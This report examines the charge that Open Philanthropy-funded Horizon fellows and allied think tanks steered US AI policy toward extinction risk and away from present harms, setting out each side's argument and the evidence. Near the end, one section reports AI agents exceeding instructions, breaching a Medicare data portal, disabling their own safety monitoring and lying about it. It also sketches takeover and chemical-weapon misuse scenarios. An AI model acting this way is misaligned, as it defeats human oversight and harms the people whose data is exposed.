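# Did Catastrophic-Risk Staff Skew Government AI Agendas? The AI Ethics Critics' Charge and the Evidence

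## Who the two sides are and how outside-paid staff enter government

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of lawmaking in the early 2020s, and the people who advised governments on it disagreed about which dangers deserved attention first. Some work on present harms, the damage AI systems already do: biased decisions, worker monitoring, job loss, surveillance and fraud. Others give priority to catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a comparable disaster through misuse or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

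Since 2023, researchers in fairness, civil rights and labor have charged that philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk paid for staff and advisers in and around government, who turned officials' attention toward extinction and the largest AI models and away from present harms. In this report, "AI ethics critics" means the people who make this charge, and "the safety side" means the funders, organizations and writers who prioritize catastrophic risk and reject all or part of the charge.

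The charge combines claims that need different evidence. A fellow working in a senator's office has access, but may not have added a subject to the agenda, the set of problems officials are actively working on. A subject can also join the agenda without displacing another. Displacement would mean that officials did less about, say, biased hiring software than they would have done if nobody had brought up extinction.

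### The AI ethics critics

Most of the prominent critics became known for measuring how deployed AI systems affect people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph erred on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in face recognition and similar tools. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020, when she and the company parted in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Deborah Raji, at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how outsiders can audit AI products and hold their makers to the results.

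Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, studies algorithmic fairness and co-wrote the White House's 2022 statement of principles on AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, writes about surveillance and the power of large technology companies. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that works on corporate concentration, labor and surveillance.

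These critics have also worked in government or advised it. Venkatasubramanian served in the White House science office, and Whittaker advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as did AI Now's two current directors. They have philanthropic backing too. Gebru's institute, for example, opened with grants from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. So their complaint must concern the scale of one network, how openly it operates, and which subjects it brings to government, not just the fact that people with views and outside backing have access to officials.

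### The safety side

Most of the money in dispute comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank advanced AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

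Politico's 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which brought the dispute to a wide audience, traced grants from Open Philanthropy to several institutions that Washington relies on for expertise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND, a much older research organization that has long worked with government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had earlier been CSET's founding director and then ran technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, where Jeff Alstott, one of RAND's leading AI researchers, also worked. RAND told Politico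 that its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The critics emphasize those ties. Open Philanthropy describes the OpenAI grant as support for safety work, and Moskovitz has pledged any return from Anthropic to philanthropy.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the organization at the center of the charge, is smaller than any of these. It is a Washington nonprofit that recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology and pays their salaries while they work in government offices or think tanks. These posts are called placements.

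### How a placement works

Congress had outside-paid staff long before it had AI fellows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* (2022), a sponsoring employer, professional association or other organization often pays the fellows, and an office usually joins an existing program instead of creating the position itself.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which describes each stage of the fellowship. Horizon selects applicants through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, fellows train part-time and mostly online in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, Horizon provides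 introductions and interview practice, and each office decides whether to make an offer. During the placement, Horizon pays the salary ($130,000 for a standard fellow, $78,000 for a junior one, $190,000 or more for a senior one) and the host directs all the work. A term lasts six months for junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks, and a year for everyone else, with a possible second term.

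On paper, nobody at Horizon assigns fellows tasks. If placements steer policy, they must do so mainly through who gets into the pool, what fellows learn in training, and what they already believe when they reach the office. Selection is therefore important, and the evidence on it is mixed. Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the program does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Yet Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, under which the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also included a disclaimer that candidates were not expected to hold a particular worldview, and the language about shared interests no longer appears on Horizon's own page. Self-selection may matter as much as screening. A site for the effective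 altruism movement advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the headings of AI safety, information security and biosecurity.

### The law behind it

For executive agencies, the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets people move temporarily between the federal government and states, universities and certain other bodies. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code covers a nonprofit if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explains how assignments work. An agency certifies the nonprofit once, and other agencies can accept that certification. The agency and the nonprofit sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the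 agency head can extend by two more. They negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. An assigned person may lead projects and assign work but may not perform other supervisory duties, such as performance reviews.

Federal ethics law applies throughout the assignment. Among other things, it bars assigned staff from taking part in matters in which an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. That rule does little to constrain a sponsor that has strong opinions but no financial interest.

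OPM's guidance says that agencies should not give permanent appointments to people on assignment and that the assignment program is not meant to help anyone change careers. But Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a public service career, and reports in its call for applicants that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Many of those alumni will have served in Congress or at think tanks, where the guidance doesn't apply, so the figure doesn't prove a breach. It does mean that a count of current fellows understates how many people the fellowship has brought in.

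Politico wrote that the 1970 Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. This looks like a simplification. The Act's list of federal agencies includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or committees. The Act also covers "similar agencies" of the legislative branch if OPM approves them, but a senator's staff is hard to describe that way. Each chamber's ethics rules clearly do apply to fellows in Congress.

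According to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), a Senate fellowship must primarily benefit the fellow's education, and the supervising senator judges whether it does. The senator's office must file a form when an outside-paid person arrives, every quarter after that, and when the person leaves. The House Committee on Ethics applies a similar educational test. Both chambers restrict work on matters that involve the sponsor's interests. The Senate's wording refers to "the individual company or industry" that provides the funding, and it is not obvious how that applies to a charity with views on AI policy.

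Enforcement has been poor. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compared 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, drawn from the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, with the Senate's files. Only 42% of those fellows had filed at least one of the two required forms, and 30% had filed both. The House kept no such records, POGO's Tim Stretton told a congressional committee in testimony published as *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*.

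POGO also found that a correctly completed form can reveal little about who funds a fellowship. The donors to one organization that sends fellows to Congress included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute, but its fellows listed only the organization as their source of pay, which was all the rules required. A Horizon fellow's form could likewise name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy. All these figures predate Horizon, so they are not evidence of misconduct by its fellows. They do suggest that anyone who uses the public files to trace who pays for congressional staff will miss a lot.

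### Other programs of the same kind

When Politico asked about Horizon, both Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson pointed to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and to AAAS. The comparison is fair in terms of how fellows are paid and placed. AAAS works with more than 30 partner organizations, many of which choose and pay their own fellows while AAAS helps find them an office.

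Conflicts have come up there too. POGO describes a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while working for a Senate committee on an energy bill that would probably have benefited the society's members. The senator in charge thanked him by name when the bill passed the Senate, and the committee later hired him. Horizon differs in that a single donor with a strong position on AI launched it and has supplied much of its money, whereas AAAS fellows come from dozens of sponsors with different interests.

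### Horizon's history and size

Zwetsloot had helped start CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and found that people with technical knowledge but no policy experience were risky to hire. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis because he had no legal entity of his own. It provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Zwetsloot said the plan was always for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and that Horizon turns away donors who want specific policy outcomes.

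Horizon also drew other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Moskovitz and Tuna remained a large source of money. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in 2025 that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times that first year's spending. The same article counted nine fellows placed with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, so the program is not a partisan operation.

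In the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in the offices of senators then drafting AI bills. Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, as reproduced by Binghamton University, advertises a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni, up from more than 85 in the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice a year earlier. In July 2026 Horizon was also recruiting for a faster track, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced people who can go straight into executive branch offices. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000, and $250,000 or more for senior fellows. This track sets AI security as the subject of the work in advance, while the regular fellowship lets the fellow and host decide.

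The hundred or so fellows and alumni should probably be compared with the few congressional staff who follow AI closely, rather than with the many thousands of people who work for Congress alone. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable profile by an adviser to donors, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government below 1%. Politico found supporters and critics agreed that the network grew because Washington had so few technical staff. When expertise is that scarce, one fellow in the right office could matter a great deal, but the office also has a good reason to want the fellow, whatever the sponsor believes.

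### Where US policy stood before 2023

When the critics say something has been lost, they have in mind the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. It set out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective; they should not discriminate; people should have control over data about them; people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result; and people should be able to turn to a human instead. The document dealt with present harms, with examples from medicine, hiring, credit, housing and policing, and did not address human extinction.

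The *Blueprint* also bound no company and created no right that anyone could enforce in court. Federal AI policy at the time included national security measures too. Three days after the *Blueprint*'s release, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Anyone who argues that catastrophic risk pushed present harms aside has to compare later policy with this starting point, which was ambitious but had little legal force.

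ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months after Horizon's first fellows were recruited. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a series of closed AI Insight Forums in September, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and the British government held its AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2. Public alarm, the open letters and the new staff all reached officials at nearly the same time, so their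 effects are hard to tell apart.

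## The critics' argument, step by step, with the replies to each step

The AI ethics critics have mostly made their charge in interviews and short essays, a piece at a time. Assembled into one argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Funders who fear an AI catastrophe choose staff who put catastrophe first.
2. Those staff shape what government offices work on.
3. Officials can give AI only limited attention.
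4. So present harms get less of it than they would have.
5. The risks that gain attention are speculative, and the harms that lose it are real.

The critics need the last claim because moving officials onto catastrophic risk would be a public service if AI really were likely to kill everyone. They therefore have to show both that attention moved and that it moved to a less deserving problem. The safety side can dispute any of the five claims, and its members don't all dispute the same one.

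### Whom the funders choose

The critics' best document here is the 2022 recruitment notice that welcomed candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The rest of their evidence is outsiders' impressions of the network. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," Raji said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Venkatasubramanian compared it to the web of influence that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington by "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He also thought effective altruism's presence on campuses mattered because people hold on to the views they form as students.

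Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon was running the fellowship on its behalf. He added that Open Philanthropy supports many AI policy groups that don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Zwetsloot said Horizon's fellows hold a range of views on AI's existential dangers, and CSET's spokesperson said some of its researchers emphasize real-world harms.

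These replies address only the claim that someone at the foundation hand-picks believers. The critics' argument also works if the fellows select themselves, and the fellows probably do lean toward worry about catastrophe, since an effective altruist site advertised the fellowship. But a group can lean that way without being close to "homogenous", and we can't tell how strong the lean is from who pays the fellows. Finding out would require asking fellows what they believed when they arrived, and asking other technology staff in Congress the same questions.

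### What a fellow can change

An Open Philanthropy web page that Politico found listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among fellows' possible duties. The Senate offices played this down. A spokesperson for Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the senator decides his own policy and his Horizon fellow always works under senior aides. Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. Offices would probably say such things whether or not they were true, so these statements don't settle much. Political science offers better reasons for doubt, though some of them also support the critics' case.

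John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a classic study of how subjects reach officials' attention, drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation in and around the federal government. Kingdon distinguished the agenda, the subjects officials take up, from the alternatives, the specific proposals they then choose among. He found that visible people, including presidents and their senior appointees, prominent members of Congress and the press, have the most influence over the agenda, while specialists out of public view, including congressional staff, have more influence over the alternatives. He also found that problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately, and that a proposal gets its chance when the three briefly come together, which he called a policy window.

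On Kingdon's account, ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 put AI on the Senate's agenda, and no fellow could have done as much. But AI had little fixed content as a subject that spring. A senator who wanted to act on it could have backed audits of hiring software, or tests of whether a chatbot helps people build bioweapons. Kingdon would expect staff to matter in the choice between such alternatives. His findings make it less likely that fellows got senators interested in AI and more likely that they influenced which AI problem a senator's bill addressed.

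Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) comes closer to describing what a free staff member does. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff argue that these legislators still lack time, staff and information, and can make progress on only a few of the issues they care about. A lobbyist who brings research, political intelligence and labor makes progress on one issue easier, so the legislator does more about it without changing her mind.

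A fellowship is almost a literal case of this. If the model fits, the offices that took fellows already had some interest in what the fellows were offering and would have done part of the work anyway. Their work on other issues could shrink or grow. Because a fellow makes progress on catastrophic risk easier, the office has a reason to shift effort toward it and away from other issues, which economists call a substitution effect. But the free labor also gives the office's own staff more hours to spend on other issues, such as biased lending software, which is an income effect. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is bigger. Displacement is most likely where the new subject needs the senator in person, because a fellow can add hours of drafting and research but can't add to the senator's own time.

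Hall and Deardorff's account doesn't fit perfectly, because their lobbyists help people who share their aims. An office that badly needs someone who understands AI may take a fellow while having no view about extinction, and that office is open to persuasion. If fellows changed anyone's priorities, it was probably in offices like that.

### How scarce official attention is

Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress seemed likely to give the subject "one shot" and then lose interest, because it had no more time to spare. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the point more generally in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema. They wrote that institutions have finite resources and attention, and that "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year".

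Few people on the safety side would deny any of that. They dispute what competes with what.

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner's *The Politics of Attention* (2005), a study of how American government handles information, helps show where government attention is limited. Committees and agencies can deal with many problems at once because each has its own staff and specialty. Leaders at the top can take up only a few large issues at a time, and they tend to neglect a problem for years and then turn to it abruptly. So an agency that investigates discriminatory hiring software has no obvious reason to stop because a Senate committee is hearing testimony about bioweapons. The two issues are more likely to compete for time on the Senate floor and for a president's personal interest.

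In 2023, RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they consider AI's other effects. That fairly describes think tanks, where different people write different papers, but it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian, who was talking about how long Congress as a whole stays interested in a technology.

Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distribution* (1992) comes closest in the literature to the critics' premise. Zhu proposed that public attention is zero-sum, so that one issue can rise only at the expense of others, and found support for this in how the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit competed for Americans' attention in 1990 and 1991. But Zhu studied the public, not officials, and those three issues are plainly separate, while AI bias and extinction risk may not be. If a Senate office treats both as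 part of "AI", a surge of interest in extinction could increase its attention to AI as a whole at the expense of, say, farm policy. Both kinds of AI work could then gain even though attention is zero-sum.

### From limited attention to lost work

In October 2023 Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Raji expected the same shift and named bias, misinformation, copyright and personal privacy as the subjects lawmakers would neglect. Neither explained in much detail how the shift would happen.

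Richards and colleagues did describe a mechanism. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a loud public alarm draws many of them to the same subject. Regulators and academics can cover only some of AI's risks, and they follow the crowd, which leaves less time for problems such as surveillance, effects on workers and biased decisions. The resulting rules may also address the wrong problem. The paper's example is a limit on publishing AI models or training data, which makes sense for stopping an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control but could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Raji similarly objected that licensing advanced AI would entrench the leading companies.

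The point about badly fitted rules doesn't depend on attention being scarce. A government with unlimited time could still pass a law to prevent extinction that made bias harder to investigate. This seems a better argument than the one about attention, since anyone can check it against the text of a bill.

The essay's other main claim, that the competition runs in one direction, is weaker. Richards and colleagues write that putting existential risk first "may impair our ability to mitigate known risks", whereas "The converse is not true." But if attention is finite, time spent on bias is also time taken from extinction. They seem to have in mind a side benefit of work on today's flawed systems. They argue that any route to extinction passes through many points where people could step in, so this work also makes a later disaster less likely. That may be true, but people on the safety side see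 benefits flowing the other way too, and Richards and colleagues accept one of them, that discussing rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

### A smaller share or less work?

Critics and defenders can both be telling the truth if critics report the share of hearings on present harms and defenders report the number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that congressional committees hold 10 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them on present harms. A few years later they hold 40, of which 24 are on present harms. The share has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number of those hearings has tripled.

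Neither has shown whether any displacement took place. That depends on how many hearings on present harms the committees would have held if nobody had campaigned about extinction. Perhaps ChatGPT alone would have led them to hold 40 hearings, with 80% on present harms, as before. In that case, there would have been 32 hearings on present harms, 8 more than were held, and the campaign would have displaced those 8 even as the total number of hearings rose. Or perhaps the extinction warnings caused most of the rise, and without them the committees would have held 15 hearings, 12 of them on present harms. In that case, the campaign would have doubled the number of hearings on present harms while reducing their share of the total.

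Displacement is the number of hearings that would have happened without the warnings of catastrophe minus the number that did happen. With the same 24 hearings on record, displacement is 8 if ChatGPT drove the boom (32 − 24) and −12 if the warnings did (12 − 24). A negative number means that the warnings increased the number of hearings.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to approximate it. They could compare offices that took fellows with similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived. They could also track another technology issue that had no extinction campaign. A simple count from before and after 2023 isn't enough, whichever side it favors. Hearings are also an imperfect measure of what Venkatasubramanian feared, since Congress could triple its hearings on present harms and still pass only one AI law, on a different subject.

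### Whether the two worries help each other

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most systematic reply to what they call the Distraction Argument. They are mostly philosophers, and one works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while pushing for self-regulation, it helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

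Those who dispute the critics' argument usually find that it doesn't show causation. Funding for generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT explains that rise more simply than extinction warnings do, and it also explains why the warnings grew louder.

Their evidence about politicians is less convincing. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. The signed bills show that legislators kept working on present harms, but the veto shows little about displacement, because the legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill, and a critic could reasonably count that time as lost.

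Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the two worries can reinforce each other, because people faced with a risk as large as extinction may think about the many ways it could happen, some of which involve existing problems. They cite Google search trends and continued grants to AI ethics organizations as suggestive support. Other writers on the safety side appeal to common sense, arguing that people who learn of a new danger from a technology don't usually relax about the old ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested that idea in survey experiments. Many remedies also overlap. Outside testing before release, public incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help with both biased and dangerous models.

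These replies are more persuasive about people's opinions than about how they spend their time. A Senate aide can worry equally about bias and bioweapons but have time to work on only one. The remedies also overlap only partly, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction in practice. They give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which someone focused on present harms might put first and someone focused on existential risk might consider useless.

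Their reconstruction also has no premise about staff placements. It concerns public discussion, so it does little to test whether donors chose like-minded staff or whether those staff changed a bill. A reader could accept all of it and still think Horizon's fellows had steered a particular office.

### How speculative the risks are

Raji called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Venkatasubramanian called it "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims are based on, how likely they are to come true, and how certain anyone is about them.

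Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of the skeptical case. They write that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and they think none of these applies to AI as it stands. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it has reason to keep them alive. It can't hunt anyone unless someone gives it control of weapons. The people who build data centers control its effect on the climate. Humanity would become dispensable to a superintelligent AI only if the whole economy, from mining to chip-making, could run without human labor, and people would have many chances to intervene before then.

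They also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. This kind of calculation ranks risks by their probability multiplied by the loss they would cause. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the product infinite, so even a very unlikely risk outranks everything else.

That is a good objection to anyone who relies on infinite stakes, but the case for concern doesn't need them. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. The dispute is then whether 1% is a sensible figure, which is what Venkatasubramanian was asking, and there is no agreed way to measure the probability.

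Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later opportunities to intervene may be of little use. A system that far outperformed people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets and talk humans into supplying what it needed. They also distinguish that scenario from misuse, which doesn't require superintelligence. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system built to find medicines could instead propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. When the critics used the phrase "science fiction", it was already a poor description of that risk, though it fitted an AI takeover better.

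At the end of 2025, skeptics were still disputing predictions of an AI takeover. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examined the chain of claims behind two prominent warnings published that year: that AI would trigger an explosion in its own intelligence, become superintelligent and turn lethal.

AI-driven hacks and other events in 2026 further alarmed people who study the subject, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News,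 in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions and interfere with the systems meant to watch them, so that risk is no longer speculative. Extinction still is, because none of these agents came near the conditions that Richards and colleagues set out, and the economy still needs people. But Raji's "caricature" has held up less well than Venkatasubramanian's questions.

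The incidents also make the camps' concerns harder to separate. A breach of a health data portal is a privacy violation, and Raji listed privacy among the neglected present harms. But the incidents can't show that officials spent their time well in 2023. Fellows and senators had to act on what people knew then, and a worry that later gains support may still have produced a bad bill.

### Whittaker's moral objection

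Meredith Whittaker makes a different complaint, which would stand even if present harms had lost nothing.

It came out of an exchange about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might destroy humanity. Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker called this stunning in an interview that month, Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said AI was already harming Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and that the harm could well be existential for them. She took Hinton's remark to mean that those harms weren't existential to him.

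Whittaker put the argument more carefully in an interview with Slate, which the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes. She said that treating AI as an emergency only when it endangers the most privileged people implies that threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". She is objecting to the standard for deciding which harms are serious, and that standard would be just as unfair if committees held 32 hearings on present harms instead of 24.

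The obvious reply is that people rank extinction first because it would kill everyone, including the poor. Someone who cares about the number of victims would be just as worried by a threat to billions of poor people that spared the rich. Ranking one harm above another also doesn't mean the lower one is unimportant. A doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken arm still thinks the arm needs treatment.

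That reply works against Whittaker's guess that men like Hinton fear losing their place as the most powerful beings in the world, which she had no way of knowing. It works much less well against her point about who gets heard. Gebru had lost her position at Google in 2020, and Whittaker says the company pushed her out too, in part for organizing employees against a military contract, though Google says she chose to leave. By Whittaker's account, Hinton didn't support either woman at the time. When he left Google, the press treated his warning as news from the father of the field. Some people who give priority to extinction should probably accept all of this, and none of them would have to change their estimate of the risk to do so.

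Whittaker also makes the ordinary claim about distraction, telling Fast Company that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from the handful of corporations that control the technology. Because that claim is about effects, it needs the same evidence as Buolamwini's. The moral objection can't be settled by counting, and to address it, officials and journalists would have to give more credit to the people whom AI has already hurt.

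### The charge in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 several prominent critics were criticizing the heads of AI companies. In September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down because it might endanger humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that they did so just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believed, she wrote, warnings of extinction gave them a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing the damage AI was already known to do. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise described the industry's talk of apocalypse as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation.

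On September 29 Amodei, Musk and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. In an interview two days later, which appears in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accused the companies of marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent, and of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts wouldn't hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

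Gebru expanded on the motive in a November interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. As she hears it, the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She tied the latest warnings to the companies' planned share offerings and to the defense contracts they want. She also traced the pattern back to a 2015 conversation in which she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human but AI could.

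Gebru's account still includes rich backers. She named Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on existential risk, among the billionaires who put money into AI while warning about it. But she didn't mention congressional fellows. That makes her charge easier to defend in one respect, because the executives talk to the president directly and she doesn't have to show that a junior employee paid by someone else changed a senator's mind.

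It also exposes her to other replies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy by playing dangers down, and that a company which frightens the public about its own product risks stricter regulation. Senior people at two of the largest companies have also argued against talk of extinction, which is odd if such talk is good for business. Nick Clegg made the distraction argument while he was Meta's president of global affairs, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the Noema essay.

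Gebru's account of the companies' motive is also hard to test, because it fits whether or not they hold their share offerings. She told Duran that they were amplifying the danger ahead of the offerings, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to hold them.

Her claim about results is stronger. Companies that preferred self-regulation to liability would want voluntary standards, and these companies got them within weeks of warning that AI might end humanity. But the warnings helped produce this result only if the government would otherwise have been tougher. At the signing, Trump praised the executives as brilliant, called AI an amazing industry and promised to keep America's lead in it. Given those views, he might well have offered the companies voluntary standards even if they had never mentioned extinction.

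## What reporters and insiders documented in Washington

Most of what the public knows about AI staff in Washington paid by outside sources comes from Brendan Bordelon, who investigated them for Politico in the autumn of 2023. His October article named the offices where Horizon's fellows worked, and his December article described RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later opened an inquiry that drew partly on this reporting. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, has looked at the fellows' work on chip exports.

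### Where the fellows worked

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI legislation. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, all three had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on his own AI bill, and two committees that handle AI legislation.

| Office | What Politico reported about the fellow | What the office said |
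|---|---|---|
| Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | Worked on AI; attended Schumer's September forum | The fellow always worked under senior aides |
| Mike Rounds (Republican) | Worked on AI; attended the same forum | No reply |
| Todd Young (Republican) | Worked on biosecurity | The fellow did little on AI and mostly supported Young's role on a biotechnology commission |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Worked on AI; came straight from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; no comment on whether the fellow worked on his licensing plan |
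| House Science Committee | Worked on AI | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including competitiveness and fairness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked on AI; later joined the committee's permanent staff | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip factories and research |

Politico also found current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, but did not describe their work there.

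Photographs from inside Schumer's closed forum show at least two of the fellows, so they clearly had access. The photographs can't show whether the fellows spoke or what they told their senators afterward. Raji also attended the forum, so the critics weren't shut out.

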